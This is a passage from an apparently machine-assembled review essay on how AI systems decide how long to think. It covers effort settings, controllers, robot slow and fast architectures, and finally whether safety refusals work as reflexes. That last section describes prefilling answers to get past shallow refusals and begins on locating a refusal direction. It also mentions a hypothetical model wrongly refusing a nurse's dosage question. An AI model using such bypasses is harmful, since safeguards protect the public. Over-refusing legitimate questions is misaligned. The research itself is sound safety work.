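The formula is hard to apply because some steps are useful only if later steps build on them. Half a proof, for example, may be worthless unless the model writes the other half. Models also seem to neglect the stakes. *When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?* (2026) cites an experiment in which reasoning models had to divide one token budget and responded only weakly to how many points were at stake.

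### Settings, routers and trained habits

Developers used to cap the number of tokens a model could use for thinking. Google Cloud offers this kind of thinking budget for Gemini 2.5 and earlier models. Google then moved to a setting for the maximum depth of thinking, which *New Gemini API updates for Gemini 3* (Basu Mallick and Schmid, 2025) presents as a simpler control. According to Amazon Web Services, some newer Claude models don't accept a fixed thinking budget.

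In late 2026, the usual control is an effort level. Claude Fable 5.2 has five, from low to max, and so does GPT-6 Astra, as OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* shows. Anthropic's *Effort* calls the setting "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget". The user picks the level, and Claude decides how much to think about each request. According to Anthropic, the software passes the level to the model by writing it into the prompt. Output also has a separate hard limit, which can cut off an answer if the model uses too much of it on thinking.

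Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* explains that the effort level affects not only how much the model thinks but also how many files the agent reads, how much it verifies, and how far it gets through a task before checking in with the user. For Fable 5.2, Anthropic recommends starting at "high", which already provides most of the gain in capability, and warns that "max" often adds only a little. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* explains how a developer can raise or lower effort in the middle of a conversation. In both cases, a person judges how hard the work is, and the model adjusts within the effort level they set.

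A router takes the choice away from the user. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in 2025, software in ChatGPT sent each question either to a fast model or to one that reasoned at length. Willison, in *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum*, quotes OpenAI distinguishing this routing from a single model that can "decide when to think before responding". The router proved unpopular, and The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* reports that OpenAI withdrew it from free users and those on a $5 subscription, who then got a fast model by default. The article also reports that OpenAI later moved automatic switching into a settings menu. Employers could also influence the choice, because OpenAI let some business customers redirect the router's reasoning requests to a smaller model.

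A scaffold can also intervene in the reasoning. *Meta-R1* (2025) describes a separate controller that sets a budget of reasoning steps based on a problem's difficulty. The controller then inserts text that ends the reasoning and makes the model give its best available answer. A scaffold can instead prolong the reasoning by adding the word "Wait", which made models much more likely to correct planted mistakes in Tsui's experiments.

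Other developers train the length into the model. In 2025, Pranjal Aggarwal and Sean Welleck put a target length in the prompt and used a reward of the form

reward = 1 if the answer is right (0 if not) − α × |target length − actual length|

where α sets how much a missed target costs. The model learns to write about as much as the prompt requests, whether or not the problem needs it.

*Settle* (2026) trains the model to choose its own stopping point. The researchers cut a finished chain of thought at later and later points and have the model give a short answer from the reasoning up to each cut. They then train it to keep reasoning until its answer becomes stable, then stop. Stability is a sensible signal because thinking that can't change the answer has no value. But the method would also teach the model to stop at a wrong answer if that answer were stable.

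A probe can be used to stop a model early without retraining it. In 2025, Anqi Zhang and colleagues trained one to predict, from a model's internal vectors, whether an intermediate answer was right. Stopping the model once the probe's confidence was high enough cut token use by 24% with no loss of accuracy.

| Mechanism | Who holds authority | Information it uses | What it can change |
|---|---|---|---|
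| Effort level | The user, then the model | The user's view of the work, then the request and the reasoning so far | Length, and how much the agent reads and checks |
| Router | The company, sometimes the employer | The question, before any reasoning | Which model answers |
| Forced stop or continuation | The scaffold | A count of steps, or estimated difficulty | Length |
| Target length | Whoever writes the prompt | The target | Length |
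| Trained stopping | The model, as its developer trained it | The reasoning so far | Length |
| Probe | The scaffold, with a threshold the developer chose | The model's internal vectors | Length |

Of these mechanisms, only the router can switch to a different solver, and it does so before there is any reasoning to diagnose. Trained stopping and probes have the most access to the reasoning, but they can only end it.

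### Too much thought and too little

*MetaCtrl* (Wen, Han and colleagues, 2026) defines overthinking as continuing to reason after the expected benefit of more computation has fallen below its cost, and underthinking as stopping before then. The right amount of computation depends on the model as well as the problem, and it changes as the reasoning proceeds.

Their system has a controller with 4 billion parameters that reads another model's reasoning at paragraph breaks. It can let the model continue, ask for a more concise continuation, tell it to include only necessary steps, or tell it to conclude. Reinforcement learning trains the controller but leaves the reasoning model unchanged. Among correct attempts at the same problem, shorter ones earn a larger bonus:

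bonus ∝ (longest − this attempt) / (longest − shortest)

If three correct attempts take 2,000, 4,000 and 6,000 tokens, their fractions are 1, 0.5 and 0. All wrong attempts receive the same penalty, so the controller earns no extra reward for making a wrong attempt shorter. The table shows results for two smaller models derived from DeepSeek-R1, with average token counts in brackets.

| Model and test | Skipping the reasoning | Ordinary reasoning | With the controller |
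|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion, MATH-500 | 79.4% (699) | 85.2% (2,857) | 88.0% (1,644) |
| 7 billion, AIME 2024 | 40.0% (4,134) | 50.0% (10,570) | 56.7% (5,899) |
| 7 billion, GPQA Diamond | 29.3% (2,084) | 32.8% (5,349) | 42.4% (2,234) |
| 32 billion, AIME 2024 | 53.3% (3,208) | 60.0% (9,605) | 56.7% (4,951) |
| 32 billion, GPQA Diamond | 50.5% (1,627) | 52.0% (4,384) | 53.2% (1,968) |

The smaller model did better with about half the tokens, which suggests overthinking. Its gain on GPQA Diamond may be partly an artefact, because DeepSeek reported 49.1% for this model without a controller. The larger model's average accuracy across four tests barely changed, from 62.3% to 62.1%, so there the controller mainly saved tokens. Underthinking can reduce accuracy far more. On AIME 2024, Qwen3-8B scored 63.3% with ordinary reasoning and 23.3% without it.

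Other experiments have linked longer reasoning to lower accuracy. In 2025, Michael Hassid and colleagues sampled several chains of thought for each question and found that the shortest was up to 34.5% more accurate than the longest. The length may not have caused the errors, since a model that makes a mistake may write more while trying to correct it. Aryo Gema and colleagues tested this more directly that year by varying how much models reasoned. On simple counting questions padded with irrelevant details, Claude models became more distracted by those details and less accurate as they reasoned longer.

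The right amount of thought can differ between two steps of the same task. *DualSpec* (Zhong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that alternate between searching the web and opening pages. One agent answered 63.1% of 103 questions when it reasoned before every action. It answered six fewer (57.3%) when it skipped reasoning before searches, but one more (64.1%) when it skipped reasoning before opening pages. Wording a search is open-ended, whereas opening a page means choosing from a short list. The researchers built this distinction into their system, so the agent didn't have to work out which steps needed reasoning.

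### Does the model monitor itself?

In 1990, the psychologists Thomas Nelson and Louis Narens described metacognition as an exchange between two levels. The object level does the task. The meta level receives information about the object level, which they called monitoring, and acts on that level, which they called control. A student monitors her learning when she senses that she doesn't know a chapter, and controls it by rereading the chapter. Either can occur without the other, as with a timer, which controls without monitoring, or a student who knows she is unprepared but goes out anyway.

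Language model researchers use the word "metacognition" more loosely. In *Metacognition in LLMs*, Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) found that it often means only reflecting on an output and revising it. They also found conflicting studies on whether models can judge their own answers well.

A model's confidence in its answers can be good in two ways. It is calibrated if it matches accuracy on average, and sensitive if it is higher for right answers than for wrong ones. A model that reports 90% confidence in every answer and gets 90% of them right is perfectly calibrated but has no sensitivity, so its confidence can't be used to pick out the answers that need more thought.

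In *Thinking Before Thinking*, Dahal, Bakhtin and colleagues (2026) measured the sensitivity of models' confidence ratings by how often a correct answer received a higher rating than an incorrect one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.55 when it rated proofs it had just written, and 0.88 when it assessed the same proofs in a separate controlling role. The gap was smaller for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and nearly absent for GPT-5.5 on one benchmark. So a model may be able to recognise good work even if the confidence ratings it gives just after writing it are nearly useless.

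Some models seem to have information about their reasoning that they fail to use. Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?*, report that reasoning models implicitly know when to stop, but that the usual ways of sampling tokens obscure this knowledge. *Agentic Cognitive Depth* describes a broader test called MIRROR, which covered sixteen models from eight laboratories. The models' self-knowledge often failed to carry over to new domains or to change after feedback, and all the models were poor at predicting their performance on combined tasks. Even when a model had a signal about its own reliability, it might not use that signal to choose an action, which is Nelson and Narens's case of monitoring without control.

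Asking a model what it is doing is a poor way to find out. Its training text is full of people describing their thoughts, so it can produce a plausible description without observing its own processing. Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to have done this when asked how it had added two numbers.

Sloman gives a more general reason for caution. He regards introspection as a kind of perception, and any perceptual mechanism can err. People sometimes insist that they can't be wrong about how things seem to them, which Sloman compares to saying that a voltmeter can't be wrong about the voltage it reports. That is trivially true, but the reading may still differ from the voltage in the circuit. Similarly, a model that reports 90% confidence has certainly reported 90%, but its answer may be no more reliable than a guess.

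Experimenters can test whether a model monitors its own internal state by changing that state in a known way. In 2025, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic added a vector for a concept to a model's internal state, then asked whether the model noticed an unusual thought. At the best setting, Claude Opus 4.1 identified the concept about 20% of the time. The prompt contained no clue to the concept, so these successes are evidence of some real monitoring. But the model missed most of the added concepts, and the researchers could not confirm the other details it gave about the experience.

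That year, Christopher Ackerman had models choose between answering a question and handing it to a teammate. The task doesn't rely on self-reports, and it rewards a model for acting on what it knows about its own ability. Recent models could do this to a limited extent that depended on the context. These results are more relevant to thinking time than stated confidence is, because the task tests monitoring and control together.

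### A separate arbiter

A designer can assign the decision to another component instead of relying on a model to judge itself. *Thinking Fast and Slow in Human and Machine Intelligence* describes SOFAI (Slow and Fast AI). Its fast solvers use past experience to respond automatically to every problem. Its slow solvers, which usually reason with explicit rules, run only if a "metacognitive agent" calls them.

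This arbiter works in two phases to limit the effort spent on the decision itself. First it quickly checks the fast solver's answer, using the solver's confidence and past record. If the answer is good enough, or there is no time for anything else, the arbiter accepts it. Otherwise, it compares the expected gain from slow thinking with the effort it would take.

In one version, the system had to cross a grid with hidden penalties. It estimated the share of its remaining time that slow thinking would use by dividing the slow solver's average time per move by the time left, then applied an adjustment learned from experience. If the slow solver averages two seconds per move, the unadjusted share is 0.1 with 20 seconds left and 0.5 with four. The system used slow thinking only if the expected gain, on a comparable scale, exceeded the adjusted figure. The results are averages over ten grids.

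| Solver | Length of path | Reward (closer to zero is better) | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast only | 21.55 | −621.68 | 26.28 |
| Slow only | 11.47 | −208.07 | 235.84 |
| SOFAI | 16.31 | −156.37 | 99.61 |

SOFAI incurred the smallest penalties and took less than half the slow solver's time, although the slow solver found shorter paths. After about 150 journeys, SOFAI relied mostly on the fast solver, which by then had enough experience.

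The arbiter can change the method, because the slow solver is a different procedure, not a longer run of the fast one. In a version built for planning, the fast solver is a language model fine-tuned on plans, and the slow one is a conventional planning program. A checker simulates the language model's plan and measures how many of the goals it achieves. If the plan achieves too few and there is time, the arbiter calls the planning program. But the arbiter can establish only that a plan failed, not why, and it can choose only among the solvers its designers supplied.

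The grid version has another process that comes closer to Beaudoin's stricter sense of meta-management, because the system evaluates its own decisions about when to deliberate. After every 25 journeys, the arbiter takes some recent ones in which it used the fast solver and simulates how they would have gone with the slow solver. It then adjusts how readily it calls the slow solver.

Sloman had argued for leaving such decisions to a separate module that monitors the context and switches control. Otherwise, each of the other modules would have to keep testing whether it should continue and which module should take over. SOFAI's designers give a similar reason. They wanted to add and remove solvers freely, which would be difficult if every solver had to know about all the others.

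### When a diagnosis changes the method

More thinking helps little if the model is considering the wrong kind of answer. *When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?* distinguishes computation that improves the output of a fixed model from an action that makes a new family of hypotheses available. For example, someone fitting a straight line to points on a curve needs to try a curve rather than keep refining the slope.

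By this standard, MetaCtrl is a weak case of meta-management. Its controller reads the reasoning and acts on it, but its four actions only continue, shorten or end the current approach. The controller cannot flag a false assumption behind that approach or prompt the model to try another.

*Deep Reasoning in General Purpose Agents via Structured Meta-Cognition* (2026) describes DOLORES, an agent that builds a new method for each task. A language model writes a small program that divides the task into parts. Code handles exact steps, such as counting, and model calls handle steps that need interpretation, such as working out that "the City by the Bay" means San Francisco. Parts that are still too hard go back to DOLORES to be divided further. DOLORES scored 24.8% higher on average than the strongest competing scaffold in each comparison.

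The paper separates what reasoning is about from how it happens. Reasoning about how to solve a problem is at the meta level, but it can still be associative, working by recognising a familiar kind of task. This would fit a model that, out of habit, divides up a research question well. DOLORES chooses its method mainly based on the task, so it can vary the method without first diagnosing a failure.

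Dahal and colleagues' Meta-Reasoning Agent bases the choice on how the work is going. A controller, which uses the same model as its workers, repeatedly assesses what the run has established, proposes what to do next, evaluates the proposals against the remaining budget, and assigns the chosen work. The proposing stage receives no explicit figure for the remaining budget, so that ideas that would use a lot of it are still considered. If a proof depends on a doubtful lemma, for example, the controller can have a worker check that lemma, and abandon the approach if the check fails. It also chooses which earlier results each worker sees, so it can start a fresh attempt without the arguments that made the last one go wrong.

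The researchers compared this with a simpler controller that chose each action in a single call, based on the whole history. Both used the same workers and had the same limit on model calls, including the controller's own. At the largest limits, the staged version scored higher in all 12 comparisons. On a test of rebuilding programs, it scored 71.5% with GPT-5.5, against 63.7% for the simpler controller. The simpler controller used only about 18% of its 1,200 calls, which looks like underthinking. But using more calls wasn't enough by itself. With Claude Opus 4.8, the simpler controller gained only 2.6 points when a higher limit took it from 376 calls to 768.

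The two versions also differed in how they stored and summarised past work, so the experiment can't isolate the benefit of diagnosis. With Opus 4.8 and a limit of 400 calls, the staged version scored lower than the simpler one (56.6% compared with 62.7%). Deciding what to think about takes computation too, and it may not be worth doing on a short job.

These systems would be easier to compare if researchers measured control separately from success. *Agentic Cognitive Depth* proposes scoring an agent's whole run from 0 to 1 on five criteria: whether it responds to context, keeps its memory consistent, coordinates its tools, revises its strategy after feedback, and monitors its own reasoning. Proxies for the last criterion include whether the agent uses more computation on harder problems, notices failures unprompted, and selects a strategy. An agent could earn some credit just by writing more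 when a problem looks hard, so the separate proxies would be more informative than the combined score. The paper leaves the benchmark to future work.

One of its proposed tests gives the agent a task with no solution. In the hotel's case, an experimenter could change the function's test to expect 3 nights for 30 April to 2 May while still expecting 3 for 30 January to 2 February. No sensible way of counting nights would satisfy both. An agent that controls only the length of its reasoning will keep adjusting the function until it gives up or reaches its limit, whereas one that can diagnose the difficulty will stop and question the test.

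## What happens when a slow model plans and a fast one acts?

An agent repairing the hotel's program can take a minute to question a test, because the test stays the same while it thinks. A robot reaching for a mug has to keep its balance, and follow the mug if someone moves it, while a large model is still working out what to do next. Robot engineers therefore run fast and slow processes at the same time, so their robots meet Sloman's demand for concurrency better than most software agents do. The engineers often call the fast process "reactive" and the slow one "deliberative", but Sloman's definitions don't depend on speed. A slow process may only be issuing commands slowly, without deliberating, so robots may fit the mapping less literally than these labels suggest.

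### Controller, sequencer and planner

Until about 1985, most AI researchers divided a robot's software into sensing, planning and execution, in that order. *On Three-Layer Architectures* (Gat, 1998) describes two problems with this design. Planning took so long that the world could change in the meantime and make the plan useless. If one step had an unexpected result, the robot carried out the remaining steps anyway, so researchers had to chase it to press the emergency stop.

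In 1986, Rodney Brooks proposed an alternative that did away with plans and connected sensors to motors through simple behaviours. His group's robots moved quickly, but the most ambitious of them, a can collector called Herbert, has no recorded run without a mistake. At least three groups then independently arrived at a compromise. Gat traces its earliest description to James Firby's 1989 thesis. It has three components, which run as separate processes:

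- The controller runs feedback loops, such as steering to stay a fixed distance from a wall. Each pass through a loop must take a short, bounded time.
- The sequencer chooses which behaviour the controller runs, and tries something else if that behaviour fails. It remembers what has happened but doesn't search through possible futures.
- The deliberator does the planning and any other slow computation. The controller may change behaviour several times before the deliberator produces a result.

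Gat thinks there is a reason for having exactly three layers. The controller keeps almost no memory, the sequencer remembers the past, and the deliberator makes predictions. Sloman would probably call both the controller and the sequencer reactive, since neither compares possible futures. The sequencer's work is also management in Beaudoin's sense, so these three layers don't match CogAff's.

A robot called Alfred used this design in a 1993 contest to deliver coffee in a maze. It had a map but didn't know where on the map it was. The controller followed the walls, the sequencer recorded each turn, and the deliberator compared the turns with the map until only one position fitted. Alfred was the only robot to finish. A safety routine in the controller slowed the robot near obstacles and stopped it if one was very close. This routine is an alarm in Sloman's sense, because it was always on,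 used simple patterns and could halt whatever the robot was doing.

### SayCan's list of skills

In 2022, Google researchers used a language model as the top tier of a kitchen robot, SayCan. The robot gave each skill *k* on its fixed list a score:

score(*k*) = *P*(description of *k* | instruction and steps so far) × *P*(*k* succeeds | what the robot sees)

The language model scored how well each action fit the request, and a network trained on the robot's experience estimated the action's chance of success. The robot multiplied the two numbers and chose the action with the highest result. Suppose someone has spilled a drink and asks for help. The language model might give "wipe the table" 0.6 and "find a sponge" 0.5. If the robot isn't holding a sponge, the chances of success might be 0.1 and 0.9, which would make the final scores 0.06 and 0.45. The robot would look for a sponge, then score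 the whole list again.

Using the 540-billion-parameter PaLM model, SayCan chose a suitable series of skills for 84% of instructions in a mock kitchen and successfully carried out 74% of all the instructions. But it chose a new skill only when the previous one ended, so it couldn't switch to another while crossing the room. It also got no feedback on whether a skill had worked. The Inner Monologue robot, which Buckner discusses later, added that feedback.

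### Two networks at two speeds

Most robots of this kind now use a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and an instruction into movements. The large model that processes the images is too slow to control a hand directly, so developers often pair it with a smaller network.

Figure's *Helix*, from 2025, describes a slow model and a fast one that together control a humanoid robot. The slow model, "System 2", has 7 billion parameters and updates 7 to 9 times a second. It condenses the scene and the instruction into a single vector and writes it to shared memory. The fast model, "System 1", has 80 million parameters. It reads the latest vector along with fresh camera images and sends out movements 200 times a second. Figure trained the two together, so errors in the movements also led to adjustments in System 2.

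Its successor adds a third network, "System 0", which has 10 million parameters and handles balance and contact at 1,000 Hz, according to Figure's *Introducing Helix 02*. System 0 learned from over 1,000 hours of human movement, entirely in simulation, and replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code. A robot using it unloaded and reloaded a dishwasher in a four-minute run of 61 actions. Helix 2.5 followed in September 2026, and 东方财富网's *具身智能短板补齐？* (2026) reports that it worked in unfamiliar places without further training.

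NVIDIA's *GR00T N1* (2025) has a similar split. Its vision-language model runs at 10 Hz and passes the action network a separate vector for each piece of image or text. The action network produces movements at 120 Hz. It starts from random noise and refines it in four steps into a chunk of 16 movements. The full model takes 63.9 milliseconds to produce each chunk. The later GR00T N1.7 uses a 2-billion-parameter reasoning model as the slow tier (NVIDIA, 2026).

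Hi Robot, a 2025 system from the American company Physical Intelligence, uses a slow model to write a short command, such as "pick up the cup", and a separate model called π0 to carry it out. The company's next model, π0.5, does both jobs with one set of weights. It first writes the next subtask, then produces a one-second chunk of 50 movements. Google's Gemini Robotics 1.5, also from 2025, again uses two models, with a planner that sends instructions in ordinary language to the action model.

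| System | Slow tier | Fast tier | What passes down | Trained together | Fast steps per slow update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SayCan | PaLM, once per skill | Library of skills | Name of a skill | No | A whole skill |
| Hi Robot | 3 billion parameters, about 1 Hz | π0, 50 Hz | Short command in text | No | About 50 |
| Gemini Robotics 1.5 | Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | Gemini Robotics 1.5 | Instructions in text | No | Varies |
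| Helix | 7 billion parameters, 7–9 Hz | 80 million parameters, 200 Hz | One vector | Yes | 22–29 |
| GR00T N1 | 1.34 billion parameters, 10 Hz | Action network, 120 Hz | Many vectors | Yes | 12 |

People can read a text command, and a developer can replace either model without retraining the other. A vector can carry details that are hard to put into words, such as the exact angle of a handle. A vector also lets developers train both models as one network. *UniFS* (2026) criticises many split designs for losing this advantage by keeping planning and control in separate modules.

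### How old is the plan?

The last column understates the problem, because a plan is already out of date when it arrives. Suppose the slow tier takes *τ* seconds per update and begins each one with a new picture. The picture behind the current plan is then *τ* seconds old when the plan arrives and almost 2*τ* seconds old when the next plan replaces it. If the fast tier runs at *f* Hz and an object moves at speed *v*, then

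steps on one plan = *f* × *τ*

distance the object can move = 2*τ* × *v*

At Helix's rates, the slow model's picture can be 0.22 to 0.29 seconds old. In that time, a mug sliding along a table at half a metre per second would have moved 11 to 14 centimetres, more than its own width. The robot can still catch it, because Helix's fast network has its own camera images and can follow the mug between updates. In GR00T N1, the action network gets the robot's joint positions directly but gets information about the mug only through the slow model's vectors. It could be reaching for where the mug was 0.2 seconds earlier, 10 centimetres from where it is now.

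Current images don't help if the goal is out of date. If someone replaces the mug with a glass, Helix's fast network receives current images of the glass, but its vector still represents picking up a mug. The network has to act on this conflicting information for up to 57 control steps.

Engineers cope with this lag in several ways. Figure trained the fast network on vectors computed from older images, matching the delay on the real robot, so that it would learn to work with slightly outdated goals. *RAVEL* (2026) adds a small image encoder that gives the action network a current view while it reuses the slow model's older output. *DAM-VLA* (Vanjani, Li and colleagues, 2026) updates each kind of input at its own rate, because some sensor signals change hundreds of times a second while an instruction may stay the same for a whole task.

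The trade-off that *UniFS* describes still applies. If the slow tier runs much less often than the fast one, the robot's actions drift away from what the situation requires, but if the two run at similar rates, the split saves little computation.

Gat's rule was that anything the controller remembers should expire after a fixed time, so that wrong information can't last. Figure describes no such limit for Helix's vector. Without one, the fast network would keep pursuing its last goal if the slow model froze.

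### Does splitting the work help?

The clearest result in favour of pairing the two comes from GR00T 2, which NVIDIA announced in November 2026. *英伟达的夏天，具身模型公司的冬天？* (易, 2026) reports that a robot using GR00T 2 alone to assemble three kinds of toy succeeded in 71 to 84 of 100 attempts at each. When a reasoning model planned the task and checked progress, the robot succeeded in 97 or 98. If a part fell, the reasoning model could call another tool to deal with it and then resume the task. The experiment added planning, checking and extra tools together, so the gain may come mostly from recovering after mistakes.

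Physical Intelligence's tests of π0.5 suggest another reason for caution, which is that much of the benefit of a planning tier may come from what the action model learns during training, as with the internalised scaffolds. The full model, which wrote a subtask before moving, did best. The second-best version was trained to predict subtasks but wrote none while working.

A general-purpose model can also do well without a specialised action network. In *Can a Frontier VLM Serve as a Robot Policy for Memory-Dependent Manipulation?* (2026), GPT-6 Astra chose the positions of a robot's gripper, and a conventional controller moved the arm between them. This system succeeded in 92.1% of 800 simulated episodes. A three-tier system with Astra as its planner had scored 79.1% on the same benchmark. The two systems differed in other ways too, but performance may suffer when Astra has to pass its plans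 to a weaker model as commands.

Astra's problem is that it is slow. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) reports that it succeeded 57.1% of the time on RoboLab, a set of 120 simulated tasks, compared with 28.0% for π0.5. NVIDIA got 74.8% from Astra with a scaffold, but 易 reports that it took an average of 18.56 seconds to decide on each action. In that time, the sliding mug would move more than nine metres. On another benchmark, *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (2026) found that Astra needed 28.43 minutes per episode, over ten times as long as a family of specialised models.

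Simulations can hide this delay by pausing while the model runs. In *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies*, Galbot Team (2026) had Astra control a 30-second simulated walk, which took 250 calls averaging 39.86 seconds each. The simulated body stayed frozen during the calls, which took about two hours and 46 minutes in total. A real robot would have fallen over during the first call. *Towards Agentic Robots* (2026) makes the same point about a test of how robots respond to hazards. The test pauses while the model runs, so it measures whether the robot chooses the right response, but not whether it would respond in time.

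In the Galbot team's hybrid, Astra corrected the robot's targets and put the gripper in a good starting position, then a fast model, π0.5, carried out the movement. In 50 runs on one benchmark, the hybrid used 625 million tokens, compared with 1.13 billion when Astra controlled the robot directly. The hybrid succeeded 48% of the time.

### Software that has to answer while it thinks

Software agents face the same difficulty when a customer is waiting or a game keeps running. Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, puts a typical language model call at half a second to five seconds, and a call to a small model that only picks from a list at 10 to 70 milliseconds. A long chain of thought can take minutes.

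In 2024, Google DeepMind researchers described a sleep-coaching assistant with two parts. A "Talker" replies to the user at once, while a "Reasoner" plans and saves its conclusions about the user to a shared memory. The Talker reads whatever is in the memory when it replies, so its advice may be based on an old conclusion, much as Helix's fast network can act on an old vector. When the user asks for a full plan, the Talker can wait for the Reasoner to finish.

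In 2025, Yule Wen and colleagues tested a parallel design, AgileThinker, on games such as Snake and the cooking game Overcooked. The game moved on after the model had generated a certain number of tokens, whether or not it had chosen a move. An agent that only reacted made short-sighted moves, and one that only planned often acted too late. AgileThinker reacted and planned at the same time. Its fast process had to choose a move before each deadline but could read the planner's unfinished reasoning. It did better than either kind of agent alone as the games became harder and the time shorter.

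A fast process that reads the slow model's unfinished reasoning gets access to the plan earlier than Helix's fast process does, because Helix's slow model passes on only finished vectors. But a planner halfway through a comparison may be describing an option it is about to reject, and the fast process could act on that option.

### Interrupting a chain of thought

Suppose the agent sending the parcel to Oslo is still comparing couriers when the customer writes that Monday delivery is fine. Northway, at £30, is now the better choice, and the agent should stop looking for ways to meet the Friday deadline. If the message is instead about the office printer being out of paper, the agent should carry on. Sloman's attention filter is meant to separate messages that should interrupt planning from those that shouldn't.

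In 2025, Tsung-Han Wu and colleagues interrupted reasoning models partway through mathematics and programming problems, either to demand an answer or to supply new information that changed the problem. Models that did well without interruption could fail unpredictably, and performance fell by up to 60% when the new information came late in the reasoning.

Under time pressure, some models abandoned their reasoning and gave a wrong answer, a failure the researchers called panic. Others kept reasoning inside what was meant to be the final answer. When they received new information, some treated it as doubtful and returned to the original problem. These were 2025 models, and developers can train for interruptions, so the size of the drop is probably out of date.

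An attention filter would not have prevented most of these failures, because it decides whether an interruption gets through, and here the experimenters always put the message into the model's context. The models had trouble using the message. A person who hears that the deadline has moved can usually keep the prices she has already compared and drop only the conclusions that depended on the old deadline. A model has to do this while its context is full of arguments for the old conclusion.

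Current designs filter interruptions crudely. Hi Robot's slow model runs again after one second or whenever the user speaks, so even a trivial remark triggers it. A simple scaffold holds every message until the current call ends, including urgent ones. In *Acting While Understanding* (2026), a robot's fast tier switches to each new result from the slow tier without stopping. This keeps the movement smooth, but the slow tier cannot flag a change as an emergency.

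In AgileThinker, running two processes in parallel does part of a filter's job, because the fast process deals with whatever happens while the planner continues undisturbed. But the planner should be interrupted if its goal has just become impossible.

### Slow is not the same as deliberative

Gat assigned computations to the slow tier based on how long they took. He accepted that a slow vision algorithm could go there, even though it doesn't compare alternatives, and that the controller could contain a planner if someone built one fast enough.

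GR00T N1's slow tier seems to be slow without being deliberative. NVIDIA calls it a reasoning module, but it writes no text when it controls a robot. The action network takes its vectors from the language model's twelfth transformer block rather than its last, because this was faster and worked better. An update therefore takes less than one full forward pass, and nobody has shown full deliberation even in a full pass. Helix's slow model may do more, but a vector that represents "pick up the mug" is not evidence that the model considered picking up anything else.

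A slow tier that writes text has more room to deliberate. In *Guide, Think, Act* (2026), the large model writes out its reasoning at a low rate, and the fast network uses a stored copy of the resulting internal states. As with any chain of thought, the written reasoning may not determine the choice. Hi Robot's command to pick up the cup would look the same whether the model had compared options or produced a learned response.

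GR00T 2's fast tier is hard to classify because it predicts future camera images along with the movements. When it pushes a part into a slot, it represents what should happen on contact. This goes beyond Sloman's reactive systems, which can't represent situations they aren't sensing. But it falls short of deliberation if the network predicts only the outcome of the movement it is about to make, without comparing that outcome with those of other movements.

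### Which tier monitors the planner?

Most of these robots have no layer that does meta-management. The reasoning model above GR00T 2 monitors the tier below it and changes what the robot does if a part falls. This is management in Beaudoin's sense, because the model is supervising the assembly of a toy. Nothing in the design checks whether the reasoning model itself is stuck, for example ordering the same failed repair over and over.

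Helix's fast network has an extra output that estimates how much of the task is complete, which helps the system move on to the next behaviour. Since no controller can avoid every failure, Gat wanted each behaviour to do the more demanding job of detecting its own failures and reporting them, so that the sequencer or the deliberator could respond. An estimate that stays at 40% for a minute might serve as such a report, but only if another process treats it as a sign of failure.

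Two of the older architectures differ in which component is in charge. In 3T, the planner produces plans and the sequencer carries them out. In Gat's ATLANTIS, the sequencer controls the planner and sends it specific queries, such as which route to take, while continuing other work. Deciding when to plan is still management, and the sequencer never inspects the planner's reasoning. But it could drop a query that was taking too long, or fall back on a routine that needed no plan, which gives it some of the control that meta-management requires. The sequencer sits below the planner and is much simpler, so a process that supervises deliberation need not be the most sophisticated part of the system or occupy the top tier.

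## Do safety dispositions work as reflexes or through reasoning?

Alfred, the coffee-delivering robot, had its collision routine in its fastest component because a planner would have reacted too late. Developers of language models also want some responses to be dependable, such as refusing to help a poisoner or admitting that a task has failed. A safety disposition is a trained tendency to respond in such a way. It could be a reflex triggered by features of the request, or it could work through reasoning about who might be asking, which rule applies and what would follow from an answer.

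Suppose a nurse asks a language model what dose of a common painkiller is dangerous for a child. A model acting on reflex would decide whether to answer by the first words of its reply. It might refuse the nurse because her question resembles a poisoner's, and help a poisoner who words his question unusually. The reflex would also fail if something got the reply past the point where refusals normally begin. A model that reasoned would decide later, and changing its reasoning would change the reply. It should handle new cases better, since a rule can cover a request unlike any in the training data, but its reasoning could fail through a false premise or a rationalisation.

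### Refusals in the first few words

The early evidence favoured reflexes. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave 330 harmful instructions to Llama-2-7B-Chat, a small chat model with safety training. It began 96.1% of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The base version of the model, which had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions, but to only 2.1% when the researchers made its answers begin with "I apologize, but I cannot". For a Gemma base model, the rate fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. Base models have learned from ordinary text that people who start by refusing seldom go on to help.

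The researchers also measured how much safety training had changed the model's predictions at each position in a harmful answer. The difference at position *k* is

*D*ₖ = Σ *p*(*w*) log [*p*(*w*) / *q*(*w*)]

where *w* runs over the possible next tokens, *p* is the safety-trained model's probability and *q* is the base model's. The difference was much larger for the first few tokens than for later ones. Once a harmful answer was under way, the trained model continued it much as the base model would have. If enough of the answer was already in place, the trained models produced harmful content more than half the time.

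Qi and colleagues attribute this to training methods. The example answers people write for training rarely start to help with a crime and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal never reaches the later positions where it could lose reward. The result resembles Sloman's proto-deliberative case, with "I cannot" and "Sure" as the competing responses and the outcome settled within a few tokens.

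Training can extend the effect further into a response. Qi and colleagues made models more robust by training them on answers that start harmfully and then turn into refusals. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that a staged training method suppressed unsafe tokens between positions 20 and 100 with an average score of 9.0, compared with 3.3 for a standard method. The disposition then affects more of the response, but this doesn't make it deliberative, because a reflex can also act repeatedly.

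### One direction or several?

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for the mechanism inside 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. They averaged a model's internal vectors over harmful instructions, did the same for harmless ones, and subtracted:

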